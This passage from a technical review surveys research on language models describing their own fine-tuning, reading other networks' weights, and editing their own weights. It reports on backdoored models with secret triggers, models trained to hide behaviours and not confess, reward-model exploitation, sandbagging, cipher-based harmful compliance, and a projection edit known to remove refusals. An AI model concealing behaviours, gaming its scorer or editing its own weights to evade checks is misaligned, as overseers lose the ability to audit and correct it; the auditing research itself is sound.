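|---|---|---|---|
| Taking risks | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Writing insecure code | 82 | 85 | 87 |
| Eliciting the word "ring" | 72 | 66 | 66 |
| Eliciting the word "spring" | 68 | 56 | 61 |

Some of the questions have only two possible answers, so guessing could score fairly well. But adding the vector for risk while asking about code, or the reverse, gave matching answers only 10 to 22 per cent of the time. The high scores therefore depend on the specific training.

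### One push that changes both behaviour and description

It is striking that a single vector works as well as fine-tuning, and the arithmetic of the smallest LoRA adapters helps to explain it. Such an adapter changes a weight matrix by the product of two vectors, *b* and *a*, so for an input *x* it adds

$$\Delta W x = b\,(a^{\top}x)$$

If *a* is (1, 2), *b* is (3, −1) and *x* is (4, 1), then *a*ᵀ*x* is 6 and the adapter adds (18, −6). Another input would change the 6, but the adapter would still add a multiple of *b*, so it can only move activations along one line.

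Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, found that larger adapters behave in much the same way. Their adapters could have pushed Gemma 3 12B in 64 different directions, but after training the vectors they added lay along almost the same line, even when the model read an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. The researchers applied the logit lens to the vector from a model trained to avoid risk, and the top words included "cautious" and "lowering". They suggest that the original model already has a general representation of risk or caution, which many parts of the network use, and that fine-tuning pushes the activations toward it.

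On this account, a model can describe its training without examining itself. The push that makes the risky lottery more attractive also makes "risk-seeking" a more likely answer, just as an injected vector for "bread" makes a model more likely to say "bread". Lindsey instead thinks that the self-descriptions require privileged access, and he takes the success of a single vector as evidence of a mechanism like the one in his injection experiments. The two explanations predict different answers to questions that aren't about the model, since a general push toward risk should also change how it describes other people's preferences.

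A general push explains the results of Plunkett and colleagues less convincingly, because one direction is unlikely to hold the 500 unrelated numbers that described their 100 characters.

If the same training changes both a model's behaviour and its description of that behaviour, it can also make the description less accurate. Agarwal (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to avoid garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce and sugar in recipes. One version learned to imitate recipes in which a program had replaced these ingredients with substitutes, and another received a reward for leaving them out. In both versions, the share of dishes for which the model chose none of the five rose from 4 per cent to about 90 per cent. When asked which traditional ingredients it would avoid, the model named 0.48 of the five on average before training, but only 0.16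 after imitation and 0.07 after training with rewards.

The training seems to have suppressed the ingredient names themselves, since the models also became much less likely to mention them when describing what a professional chef would use. That would make it hard for a model to list the ingredients it avoids. Yet when Agarwal asked what the model would personally use, the answers predicted its recipes with 87.8 per cent accuracy, about 10 points better than guessing from how often it avoided each ingredient. The study covered only one model and five ingredients, but it shows that a model can reliably follow a rule that it can't list.

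### Training a model to describe its change

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, tried to make such descriptions reliable through training. They produced thousands of fine-tuned versions of a model, so that they knew what each change had done, and trained a single LoRA adapter to make any of these versions describe its own change. They call the method diff interpretation tuning (DIT). If *M* stands for the original weights, Δ*ᵢ* for the change in version *i* and *A* for the adapter, training minimises

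$$\mathcal{L}(A) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_{M+\Delta_i+A}(y_i \mid q)$$

where *q* is the question and *yᵢ* the correct answer for that version. The three sets of numbers simply add up. If an original weight is 0.50, fine-tuning adds 0.03 and the adapter subtracts 0.01, then the model computes with 0.52. The question and the adapter are the same for every version, so only Δ*ᵢ* can reveal which answer is right. This avoids a problem with tests of activation readers, where the text may already contain the answer.

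In one experiment, the researchers trained each of 4,760 versions of the model to bring up a particular topic only when the user's message contained a certain code. One version referred to the NBA, the American basketball league, only if the message began with "Your SEP code is" and a number starting with 432. Training kept its answers to messages without the right code close to those of the original model. The researchers trained the adapter on 4,660 versions, then asked the other 100 "What topic were you trained on?"

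In another experiment, each of 8,860 versions of the model learned from 100 stories about one invented news event. The adapter had to make the model report the event's headline, which the stories never stated. The researchers again tested 100 unseen versions, and a judge model rated each answer from 1 to 5 for similarity to the actual headline.

| Method | Topic, Qwen3-4B | Topic, Gemma 3 4B | Headline, Qwen3-4B | Headline, Gemma 3 4B |
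|---|---|---|---|---|
| One direct question | 1.21 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Twenty questions | 1.38 | 1.55 | 1.98 | 2.25 |
| Eliciting the behaviour | 4.73 | 4.62 | 3.65 | 4.11 |
| DIT adapter | 4.76 | 4.82 | 4.22 | 4.56 |

The twenty questions were directly about the training data in the headline experiment, while in the topic experiment they were ordinary questions that might lead the model to mention its topic by accident. In both experiments, another model, o4-mini, guessed the answer from the replies. "Eliciting the behaviour" means asking the twenty ordinary questions with the correct code, or asking the model to write a news story.

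For hidden topics, the adapter did as well as an investigator who knew the code. An agent based on GPT-5.1, which could ask both the original and the changed model 20 questions, did worse than the fixed set of ordinary questions. The adapter's advantage was smaller for headlines, because anyone who thought to ask for a story could learn most of the answer.

The adapter also worked for a kind of trigger that was not in its training data, an invisible character in place of the code. It was trained only on the smallest possible LoRA changes, but it could describe larger ones too. When fine-tuning had changed all of a model's weights, the adapter still scored 4.58 on Gemma, but only 2.75 on Qwen.

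An adapter trained on topics scored only between 1.08 and 1.25 on headlines, and one trained on headlines did no better on topics, so neither had learned to describe weight changes in general. Adapters trained to report the secret code instead of the topic got none of the 100 test codes right for any of five models.

Goel and colleagues suggest that codes may be inherently harder to find, though they concede that this is partly speculation. For example, a short program may answer "yes" only when a scrambled version of its input matches a stored string. Anyone reading the program can see that it can answer "yes", but it is hard to find an input that makes it do so.

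The adapter's failure to recover the code is a clue to how it works. The code and the topic both shape the weight change, so a method that could read anything in that change should sometimes recover either one. An adapter that sets off a version of the hidden behaviour and names the result would find the topic but miss the code. Goel and colleagues do not settle whether their adapters work mainly on weights or on activations.

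### Reporting behaviours that a model hides

*Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) extended this method to a much larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, and to more varied behaviours, including harmless quirks, bad advice and errors that appear only when the model corrects spelling. A further stage of preference training (DPO) taught the adapter to favour accurate reports over invented ones.

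They tested the adapter on AuditBench, a set of 56 models with concerning hidden behaviours, such as covertly promoting one country's interests. AuditBench's developers had also trained the models not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, succeeding if any was right. It succeeded 59 per cent of the time with the adapter, 53 per cent with the best other tool, and 44 per cent with the best other tool that used a model's internals.

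The adapter tended to describe what a model does and miss the reason or the trigger. A model trained to exploit 52 biases of the system that scored its answers revealed 16 of them with the adapter and 2 without it. Even with the adapter, its answers never mentioned the underlying aim of getting high scores. Other models had learned to answer harmful requests written in a cipher. Using the adapter and a program that summarised its answers, the researchers identified that the models would answer harmful requests 57.8 per cent of the time, but the adapter's answers never mentioned the cipher. Shenoy and colleagues attribute this to the ciphers' names appearing only in users' messages, which the models had not learned to write.

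The adapter often reported behaviours from its training set in models that did not have them, which is a serious weakness. It reported deliberate underperformance in 33 per cent of answers from two models that did underperform on purpose, but also in 15.8 per cent of answers from models that did not. Its training also biases what it reports. When the researchers added harmless role-play to its training, correct reports on AuditBench fell from 40.5 to 25.6 per cent on average.

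A much simpler intervention, adding one trained vector at a single layer of Qwen3-14B, also helped, making correct reports 2.4 times as frequent. As with the vector that helped Gemma report injections, the information must already be in the model's activations, and Shenoy and colleagues conclude that training mainly gets the model to express it. They do not claim that this is introspection in the sense used by Binder and colleagues.

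Any adapter also changes the model it is supposed to describe. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) trained models to predict their own tendency to agree, and the training changed that tendency, most of all in Llama. Llama's predictions then partly described its old behaviour. Gemma hardly changed, and its predictions fitted its new behaviour better.

### Comparing the two models from outside

An outside investigator who has both the original and the fine-tuned model can subtract one's activations from the other's. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran both models on 10,000 ordinary web texts. For each of the first five tokens *j*, they averaged the difference at the middle layer:

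$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big(h_j^{\text{tuned}}(x_n) - h_j^{\text{original}}(x_n)\big)$$

They then used Patchscopes to turn this vector into words, and also added the vector to the model's activations while the model generated text. The results often revealed what the model had been trained on, even though the web texts were unrelated to that training. One Qwen model had acquired a preference for cats from training on sequences of numbers. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model with the vector added mentioned a "cozy cat coffee".

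The researchers gave such results to an agent based on GPT-5 and tested it on 33 fine-tuned models. With five questions to each pair of models, the agent identified the general aim of the training for 91 per cent of them. An agent that could only chat with the models identified it for 39 per cent, even with 50 questions.

Minder and colleagues think these traces are mostly overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, a model can reduce its error by favoring cakes whatever the text. Removing this bias from the activations made the models worse at predicting their fine-tuning data, but made two of the three models tested better at predicting ordinary text. Mixing in a tenth as much unrelated text during training weakened the traces considerably. When there was as much unrelated text as fine-tuning data, no agent averaged above 2 on a five-point scale. Ordinary chat training left little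 or no readable trace.

These results are also a reason for caution about the self-describing models. Many of them learned one narrow behaviour from artificial data, so their adapters may have relied on unusually strong signals. Goel and colleagues' hidden-topic models are a harder case because training kept them close to the original model whenever the code was missing, but that may not have removed every trace.

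Fine-tuning that leaves only a weak trace in the activations may still leave a readable one in the model's next-token scores. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) compares only these scores before and after fine-tuning, and counts which tokens' scores fine-tuning most often raises across many texts. The method does not ask the model about itself. It found more relevant words than activation differences did at every ratio of unrelated text to fine-tuning data tested, including two to one. On models with planted biases, one pass found words related to about a third of the biases.

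### Knowledge of effects

Unlike the self-describing models, the outside methods can compare the fine-tuned model with its original. If fine-tuning raises the result of one calculation from 2 to 3.5, the next layer receives 3.5 and no record of the earlier value.

An adapter may make up for this by learning what is normal for the original model, since its training covers many versions of that model. Shenoy and colleagues tested whether the adapter reports only what is new. When they planted a behaviour after training the adapter, it reported the behaviour 22 to 26 per cent of the time. When the behaviour was already in the original model before adapter training, the adapter reported it 8 to 10 per cent of the time, and without an adapter it was never reported. The adapter can therefore describe a model's existing tendencies as well as new ones, though less often.

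The models' correct reports are about topics, facts and habits that show up in their writing. Neither Goel and colleagues nor Shenoy and colleagues asked a model which layers or matrices had changed. Their studies therefore show that models know something about the effects of a weight change, but not that they know anything about the weights. A model might report that it now favours risky bets, but it would need another method to find the weights responsible.

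## Reading a network's weights as numbers

One way to find the weights behind a behaviour is to give a language model the network's weights as numbers. On 2 November 2026, Rikiya Takehi, Jayden Teoh, Alex Zhang and Omar Khattab of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published the blog post *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, in which GPT-6 Astra read, repaired and wrote the weights of other networks.

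In weight-space programming, a general-purpose language model reads and writes a network's weights directly, guided by a description in words. It does this without an optimiser, the program that adjusts weights step by step in ordinary training. In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) repeated the experiments with Claude Opus 5.5 and quotes the post's results. The figures for Astra's original runs come from that paper.

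### What GPT-6 Astra could read

The simplest task used small networks that play video games on a 10-by-10 board. Each network receives a separate copy of the board for each kind of object, such as the player's piece, moving objects and rewards. The prompt explained these inputs and listed each on its own line, followed by the weights connecting it to the next layer. One line might hold the 32 weights for "player's piece in row 10, column 4". Astra read about 17,000 numbers per network and had to name the game without a list of possible games.

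| What Astra had to identify | Weights per network | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| The game a network plays | about 17,000 | 4 of 4 |
| The shape a small image generator draws | 23,824 | 3 of 3 |
| The language of a small transformer's training text | 7.2 million | 6 of 6 |
| Which of two language models is sycophantic, from weights alone | about 270 million | 0 of 4 |
| The same, with attention patterns | about 270 million | 3 of 3 pairs |

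The image generators were diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture step by step. Astra named the circle, the square and the triangle, but drew them as outlines, although the models produce filled shapes. The researchers removed the tables that link the transformers' vectors to characters, but Astra still identified Python code, English and Japanese written in Latin letters. It also gave the exact list of attention heads that copy earlier text.

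Astra could not pick out a sycophantic model, one that agrees with whatever the user suggests, from the weights. It succeeded once it could write prompts and see which tokens each model attended to.

These tasks differ in what Astra was allowed to do. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) cites the programmer Matthew Honnibal's objection that only three of the post's experiments used raw weights alone. Every experiment on a language model also used Python.

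Astra also repaired networks and wrote new ones. When a simulated car drove into a ramp and stalled, Astra changed 3.5 per cent of the controller's 171,664 weights in one reply, and the car then succeeded in all 1,024 test runs. Starting from weights of zero, Astra wrote a network that scored 517 at the game Breakout, compared with 25 for a network of the same design after 500 million steps of training. The trained network was probably a weak baseline, since Goworek and colleagues note that a tuned version of the same training method reached 679, though perhaps under different conditions.

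### The edit that stopped a model from looping

The post's most discussed result concerns Qwen3.5-0.8B, a language model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. On the 500 maths problems in MATH-500, 93 per cent of its answers reached the 32,768-token limit and were cut off, usually because the model was repeating itself. Astra could analyse the weights and test its edits on 50 batches of practice problems. The post calls each batch a forward pass, although every answer in it takes thousands of runs of the model.

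Astra traced the looping to one direction that the MLPs of layers 15 and 19 write into the residual stream. An MLP's last matrix has a column for each of its units, and each unit adds its column to the stream, multiplied by the unit's activation *a*. If *u* is the unwanted direction, subtracting a multiple *c* of it from 64 columns changes the MLP's output by

$$-\,u\sum_{j=1}^{64} c_j\,a_j$$

The size of the correction depends on the activations, which depend on the text. The edit changed 131,072 weights, or 0.016 per cent of the model, across two layers with 1,024 entries per column.

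| Measure | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 7.9 | 48.1 |
| School maths problems (GSM8K) | 13.8 | 67.1 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 21.0 | 62.3 |
| MATH-500 answers cut off at the limit | 93.0 | 33.1 |

The edit removed a habit that kept the model from finishing, but there is no sign that it added any mathematical skill. In Kundu's runs, every MATH-500 answer that the unedited model finished was correct. Astra also failed to improve Gemma 3 270M, a small model that rarely loops, whose score went from 6.8 per cent to between 7.0 and 7.7. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (Oksanen, 2026) reports that Takehi and colleagues conclude that editing can remove an obstacle to an ability but cannot supply an ability the model lacks.

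*A Bias in Disguise* (2026) confirms part of Astra's diagnosis. On looping text, the edit cut the residual stream's cosine similarity with the direction from about 0.21 to 0.065 at layer 15, and from about 0.25 to 0.099 at layer 19. But it rarely ended the loops when answers were limited to 4,000 to 8,000 tokens and sampling had no repetition penalty. Nine minutes of gradient descent on one processor produced a different edit, to 4,096 weights in the first three layers, that stopped loops under these conditions.

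Claude Opus 5.5 found yet another solution when Kundu gave it the same model and budgets. It raised the MATH-500 score from 6.7 per cent to 51.4, 55.2 and 58.1 with 10, 25 and 50 batches, whereas Astra had needed all 50 to get far. Claude also received average activations from looping and finished answers, which Astra may not have had. All three edits acted mainly on the model's output. They made the word "Wait" less likely, made the marker that ends the reasoning more likely, and multiplied every vocabulary score *z* by a factor *s*. This last change is equivalent to raising the sampling temperature *T*:

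$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{s\,z}{T}\right) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{z}{T/s}\right)$$

With *s* and *T* both 0.6, the effective temperature is 1. Kundu tested the scaling alone and got 20.9 to 22.1 per cent on MATH-500, about a third of the total gain. The scaling accounted for nearly all of the gain in following instructions.

Edits in three different places reduced the same looping, so a higher score doesn't show that the editor found the cause of the behaviour, or that the behaviour had a single cause. Oksanen notes that the post did not compare Astra with an ordinary search method on the same budget. Salloum and Ali, whose work Oksanen summarises, later built one that beat Astra's repair with fewer forward passes, although they designed it from Astra's published logs.

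### Bare numbers in a prompt

Other researchers have replicated the results for small networks. Goworek and colleagues showed the four game networks to Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 three times each, and both models named the game every time. Astra identified the image generators' shapes in 9 of 9 attempts and Claude in 8 of 9. Both models did no better than chance when the researchers shuffled the numbers within each matrix, so their answers came from the weights.

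Reading these game networks mostly means reading the first layer. If an input is never active during training, its weights get no updates and stay at their small initial values. The first layer therefore shows where each kind of object appeared, and a person can see Breakout's paddle along the bottom row or the maze in Pac-Man on a simple heatmap.

Goworek and colleagues then trained networks on three games that were not in the original experiment, two of which they had invented. Astra recovered the layouts well. In a game of Whac-A-Mole, it found all nine holes, and in an earlier network that used only six of them, it found exactly those six. It did much worse at explaining the rules. It described the player as collecting moles by stepping on them, when the player had to hit them with a separate action. In another game, an asteroid falls towards a spaceship that shoots at it. Astra described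 the movement almost exactly but missed that the ship fires the shots, and it called the game Frogger in all three attempts.

In Kundu's version of the test, the networks play Atari games from the 128 bytes of the console's memory, so the inputs do not form a picture. Claude named the game correctly in 14 of 20 attempts. It was always right about Pong and Freeway, and never about Ms. Pac-Man. It correctly found which bytes had unusually large weights, but often recognised the game only because it remembered published lists of what those bytes mean. It did not recall such a list for Ms. Pac-Man.

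Kundu also trained networks on four simple control tasks and added unused inputs and outputs so that all four had the same shape. But that shape matched one of the tasks, LunarLander, and Claude answered "LunarLander" in 26 of 28 attempts. A second version used the shape of a different published task, and Claude wrongly named that task in 21 of 28 attempts. In the other seven, it noticed that some inputs might be unused and answered correctly.

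*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (Ahmed, 2026) tests most directly whether models can follow a computation through a network. Ahmed gave Claude Opus 5.5 every weight of image classifiers with about 125,000 weights, but no tools or class names. Claude did well at local arithmetic. For example, batch normalisation, a rescaling step in these networks, keeps a running average that starts at 1 and retains 90 per cent of its old value at each training update. Claude saw values near 0.73, which is about 0.9³, and correctly inferred that training had stopped after about three updates.

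Claude also recognised a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of photographs, because the weights of the network's last layer separate the outputs for vehicles from those for animals. Ahmed then renumbered the outputs, which left the network's computation unchanged. Claude found the two groups at their new positions but assigned the class names in their usual order. Its interpretations of nine pairs of classes were all wrong, and it described the outputs for cars, ships and trucks as four-legged animals.

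Claude made similar mistakes with less familiar data. It mistook a network that classified satellite images with 99.57 per cent accuracy for a classifier of animal photographs. One of the network's features responded to green and pointed to the output for trees, but Claude labelled that output "frog". It also called handwritten Japanese characters MNIST, a well-known set of handwritten digits, and classified all three networks trained on photographs of fast food as CIFAR-10.

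Ahmed concludes that Claude combines local arithmetic with prior knowledge of famous datasets, and found no sign that it traces signals through the middle layers. In several sessions, Claude reported that it had only sampled those layers. Such reports are weak evidence of how it processed the weights, and most tests ran only once. Following 125,000 weights without a calculator may be impossible for any reader. Ahmed did not ask Claude to compute the output for a given input, which would have tested tracing directly. Still, the renumbered outputs show that Claude can recall a correct label even when it infers the structure behind that label from the weights.

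Models can also find signs of tampering in much larger networks without understanding them. Goworek and colleagues trained small language models to write gibberish whenever they saw a certain keyword, then gave Astra the weights of a clean and a tampered model as text files, without letting it run code. Astra identified the tampered model in all 10 attempts when the researchers had mixed the bad examples throughout training. When they had added the examples at the end, it succeeded in 7 of 10, which guessing would often match. Astra never found the keyword or described the behaviour. Its evidence was that some rare tokens had trained vectors in one model and untrained ones in the other.

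### Weights with code and test runs

Code lets a model multiply whole matrices, which makes standard techniques of interpretability research available to it. Suppose *W_E* is the table of token vectors, *W_V* an attention head's value matrix, *W_O* the matrix through which the head writes, and *W_U* the output matrix. Their product

$$M = W_U\,W_O\,W_V\,W_E$$

has a row and a column for every token. The entry in row *i* and column *j* says how much attending to token *j* directly raises the score of token *i*. If the entry for "B" and "B" is large, a head that attends to "B" makes "B" a more likely answer, so it copies.

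In Kundu's experiment, Claude used this method to look for the sycophantic model in each of three pairs of Gemma models, and chose correctly in all six attempts from weights alone. Astra had failed all four times, but Kundu's setup was probably easier. It included the table of token vectors, which Astra may not have had, and half of the training questions taught the sycophantic models to copy an answer label such as "B".

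Claude's account of where the difference lay was less well supported. Kundu measured whether the heads Claude named attended to the user's suggestion much more in the sycophantic model. None of the heads Claude named from the weights did, while all of those it named after seeing attention patterns did. Attention may be the wrong test for a claim about what a head writes, but Kundu did not check those heads in any other way.

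Claude also searched the middle layers of three small transformers for copying heads, this time without any token vectors. It used a published method that the prompt did not mention, and its answers included the right head in all 15 attempts. But it said that all three transformers were trained on English, although one was trained on Python code and another on Japanese. Its analysis suggested that the Python model used two to four times as many distinct characters as the other two, but Claude explained this away.

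Complete explanations are possible when a network has a simple design. Goworek and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5.5 and Astra to translate Astra's handwritten Breakout network into a Python program. The models could analyse the weights with code but could not run the network. Both programs chose the same action as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. Only 815 of the network's 20,486 weights were nonzero, and its units worked as on-off switches. Ordinary training makes nearly every weight nonzero and spreads each function over many units, so this result is weak evidence of how well models could decode a trained network.

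### WeightBench

*WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) tested these skills with 42 tasks on networks with 2,000 to 7 billion weights. Agents could analyse the weights with code, but the software monitored their calculations for signs that they were running the network. They could not run it at all on the reading tasks, and on some others they had a small number of test runs, so they could not keep trying edits until one worked.

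The score for a task starts from the gain *S*⁺, between 0 and 1, and subtracts for side effects and effort:

$$S = S^{+}\, e^{-2.23\,D}\,(1-0.1\,u)\,(1-0.1\,e)$$

*D* is the damage to the network's other abilities, and *u* and *e* are the shares of the edit and test budgets that the agent used. If an edit achieves 0.6 of the possible gain, does 0.05 damage to other abilities, and uses a fifth of the edit budget and half of the test budget, it scores about 0.50.

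| Kind of task | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol | DeepSeek v4-flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading weights | 0.744 | 0.928 | 0.470 |
| Repairing a network | 0.404 | 0.571 | 0.187 |
| Recognising impossible edits | 0.492 | 0.260 | 0.181 |
| Writing a network from zero | 0.829 | 0.863 | 0.000 |
| Compressing a network without data | 0.207 | 0.220 | 0.238 |

GPT-6.1 Sol's repair score is not comparable with the others because it leaves out the four tasks on looping language models. Claude Opus 5.5 scored above zero on three of those four. Each model made only one or two attempts per task. Marasini and colleagues gave zero to every run that their software flagged as a possible breach of the rules, including 11 of Opus's 77. They had not yet reviewed any of the flagged runs, so the scores are lower bounds.

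The two leading models were best at reading and writing small networks. Repairing language models was much harder, and edits often damaged other abilities. The tasks on impossible edits tested whether a model could tell if a network had a hidden skill that an edit could release or lacked the skill altogether. Opus and the two smaller Claude models did about as well as random guessing. A model trying to improve itself would face the same question, and the Qwen and Gemma results show why the answer matters.

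### From small networks to a model's own weights

None of these studies gave a frontier model its own weights. The networks that models read most successfully from bare numbers are tiny by comparison, with a few hundred to some tens of thousands of weights. Oksanen found that Astra and Claude Fable worked out the control law in a tractor-steering network with 253 weights. In a study by Liu and Yang that Oksanen summarises, Astra was reliable at 353 weights but noticeably worse at 3,457. Astra could still name the games played by networks with 17,000 weights, presumably because naming the game requires only the layout of the first layer.

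A frontier model would need code to analyse its own weights, because they would not fit into its context window. Its weight file would include the token table, which labels the network's inputs and outputs but not the layers in between. Ahmed mentions Weight Oracles, language models trained to read weights with the help of code, which simulated small transformers with up to 99 per cent accuracy. That suggests training could help, but not that the skill would extend to billions of weights.

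Prior knowledge may mislead a model more when it interprets its own weights than when it interprets an unfamiliar network's, since a frontier model was trained on a great deal of text about language models and perhaps about itself. Ahmed's renumbered outputs suggest a way to detect this. Researchers could change the weights to contradict what that text says and check whether the model's description changes too.

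The networks that models write are also quite unlike the models themselves. For *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers*, Ok and Lee (2026) asked three frontier models to build a network that answers school science questions. Free to choose the design, all three models wrote a sparse table with one fact per row, where each answer can be traced to a few lines of text. The best table answered 54.4 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 82.1 per cent for a fine-tuned Qwen3.5-0.8B. When Claude Opus 5.5 had to write its knowledge into existing designs, its networks averaged 43.1 per cent across 15 released architectures, only some of them transformers, and 36.1 per cent across small two-layer transformers of three sizes. Models thus do best when they can state what each weight means, whereas ordinary training spreads knowledge across many weights.

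These limits may not last. Goworek and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, gave the same answer, "Freeway", for 19 of 20 game networks. By July 2026, Claude Opus 5 got 28 of 29 right.

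## Language models that edit their own weights

Three studies from November 2026 gave a language model its own weights and let it change them without gradient descent, whereas in the experiments on reading weight files, one model read the weights of another. Fan and colleagues used four Qwen3.5 models with 2 to 27 billion weights, Zhang and Li (2026) used Qwen3.8-27B in *Recursive Self-Editing*, and Ling and colleagues used Qwen3.5-0.8B.

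In each study, the model looks at its graded answers to maths problems and proposes an edit to its weights. Software compares the edited and unedited versions on further problems, and the edit is normally kept only if the score rises. The score can rise through understanding or through trial and error. A control that puts random edits through the same test with the same budget helps to tell these apart. If the random edits do equally well, there is no reason to credit the model's understanding.

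| Study | Which version writes the edits | Random-edit control |
|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | The original model, throughout | None |
| Zhang and Li | The latest edited version | None |
| Ling and colleagues | The latest edited version | For some of the results |

### Removing a direction from a matrix

Many of the edits come from comparing activations on two groups of answers, such as those that failed and those that succeeded. The model averages a layer's activations over each group, subtracts one average from the other and scales the result to length one:

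$$u = \frac{\bar h_{\text{failed}} - \bar h_{\text{succeeded}}}{\lVert \bar h_{\text{failed}} - \bar h_{\text{succeeded}}\rVert}$$

If the averages are (3, 1) and (1, 1), the difference is (2, 0) and *u* is (1, 0). A layer adds to the residual stream through output matrices. To weaken what such a matrix *W* writes along *u*, the edit replaces it with

$$W' = W - \alpha\,u u^{\top} W$$

where α sets the strength. With α = 0.05, a small example gives

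$$W = \begin{pmatrix}2 & 4\\ 1 & 3\end{pmatrix}, \qquad u u^{\top} W = \begin{pmatrix}2 & 4\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad W' = \begin{pmatrix}1.9 & 3.8\\ 1 & 3\end{pmatrix}$$

For the input (1, 1), this matrix wrote (6, 4) before the edit and writes (5.7, 4) after it. For any input, the part of the output along *u* shrinks by 5 per cent and the rest stays the same. With α = 1 that part would be zero, and with α above 1 its sign would reverse.

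Researchers had already used this edit to stop chat models from refusing requests. It needs only forward passes and simple arithmetic, but it won't work unless *u* is related to the cause of the failures. A difference between averages reflects everything that distinguishes the two groups. For example, unfinished answers probably belong to harder problems, so *u* may partly represent difficulty.

### A session with one's own weights

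Fan and colleagues start each session by giving the model its graded answers to 256 practice problems. In each turn, the model can run Python code on its weights, answer practice problems with or without its current edit, or read its activations on chosen texts. It may use the network only 20 times, but one use can cover hundreds of answers. When it compares the edited and unedited weights, both versions of the model answer the same problems with the same random seeds.

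The software blocks gradients and optimisers. It also rejects edits to the table of token vectors, the final normalisation and the output matrix, and any edit that only multiplies a whole tensor by a constant, because this would act much like changing the sampling temperature. The instructions forbid edits that make the model stop thinking early regardless of the problem.

The instructions also supply much of the method. They tell the model to study its wrong and unfinished answers, find the components responsible and test changes to them at several strengths. One ready-made function computes the difference between two group averages, scaled to unit length, and another computes the projection edit. The model still has to choose the answers to compare, the layer and the strength.

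The model reasons with its original weights throughout a session, and the edited copy only answers the problems the model sends it. Every session starts from the original weights. This setup tests whether a model can improve a copy of itself, but not whether the improved copy is a better editor.

In the 27-billion-weight model's first session, an accurate reading did not lead to a useful edit. The model noticed that one of its answers repeated four sentences until it ran out of tokens. It read its activations on this answer and found that they returned to nearly the same state every 32 tokens. Fan and colleagues confirmed this period in every layer the model had read. The model then removed half of the direction separating this answer from a finished one, in ten matrices across five layers. The edit helped on ten looping problems the model had picked but made almost no difference on a broader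 set of thirty, so the model withdrew it.

In the next session, Fan and colleagues limited answers to 4,096 tokens, which made tests faster. The model hit this limit in 80.5 per cent of its answers, but 96 per cent of the rest were correct. It concluded that its reasoning was sound but that it failed to stop in time. Its activations for finished and unfinished answers differed most in the late layers, so it edited layers 56 and 48. These edits mostly did harm in its tests. It then guessed that the problem might begin earlier in the network and tried layer 8, although the activations differed only slightly in the early layers. It computed a direction from 20 finished and 20 unfinished answers and removed 5 per cent of it from the layer's two output matrices.

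Fan and colleagues tested this edit on 490 new problems, with eight answers to each and a limit of 16,384 tokens. Accuracy rose from 57.2 to 58.3 per cent. The gain was significant by the test they had chosen in advance (p = 0.038), but the margin was narrow, with 289 answers that only the edited model got right and 247 that only the original did. The direction came from reading activations, but the layer was chosen mostly by trial and error, because edits failed at the layers suggested by that reading. They did not try a random direction at layer 8, so it is unclear how much the direction mattered.

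### One number added to 48 layers

Fan and colleagues then changed the procedure so that the model could compare up to four edits at once. The software also now tested an edit on 256 practice problems that the model could not see before the model submitted it. The model submitted no edit in five of the first eight sessions. In three of these it had found none worth keeping, and in the other two it withdrew its edit after the hidden test showed a gain of only 0.2 points. The table shows the three edits it submitted, with results on the same 490 problems.

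| Session | Edit | Hidden test (points) | New problems (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Add 3.0 to a timing parameter in 7 layers | +2.5 | +0.5 | −0.9 to 1.9 |
| 2 | Projection edit in layer 63 with α = 5 | +6.6 | +4.0 | 2.3 to 5.7 |
| 8 | Add 0.5 to the same timing parameter in 48 layers | +2.5 | +6.6 | 5.0 to 8.1 |

Session 2 used the model's reading of its activations most directly. The model took the direction from its activations on finished and unfinished answers. Editing at a strength of 5 reversed the part of the output along this direction and made it four times as large. The edit raised accuracy by 4 points, which suggests that the direction is relevant, though the session again had no random direction for comparison.

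The largest gain, in session 8, came from a much simpler change. Most Qwen3.5 layers keep a fixed-size summary of earlier text, and the timing parameter helps set how fast old text fades from it. The model added 0.5 to this parameter in every such layer. The model's explanation was that the layers would then forget faster, so long reasoning would get stuck less often. Fan and colleagues report this explanation but not how the model arrived at the change. Someone who knew what the parameter does could have proposed the same change without looking at any weights.

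Five sessions kept an edit long enough for the hidden test. Four of them changed a parameter that controls forgetting, and sessions 5 and 6 moved the same one in opposite directions, which suggests that the search may have been limited. A natural control would be a short program that tries a few values of these parameters. The main experiments and appendices include neither this control nor a random-edit control. The comparisons therefore show that the edits from sessions 2 and 8 did better than no edit, but not that a language model was needed to find them.

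Fan and colleagues say that accuracy rose over the eight sessions and never fell. Each submitted edit replaced the previous one and none built on another, so the rise depends on the order of the submissions. If session 8 had come first, the later submissions would have lowered the accuracy. The hidden test could not have prevented this, because the edits from sessions 1 and 8 both gained 2.5 points on it.

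### Repairing a damaged copy

In the clearest case of reading that guided an edit, a model repaired a damaged copy of itself. Fan and colleagues overwrote eight rows of one matrix in the copy's layer 30 with noise 200 times as large as the matrix's usual spread. The copy then solved none of 200 test problems, while the intact model solved 58.5 per cent. They told the intact model, which did the editing, only that some values in the copy were corrupt.

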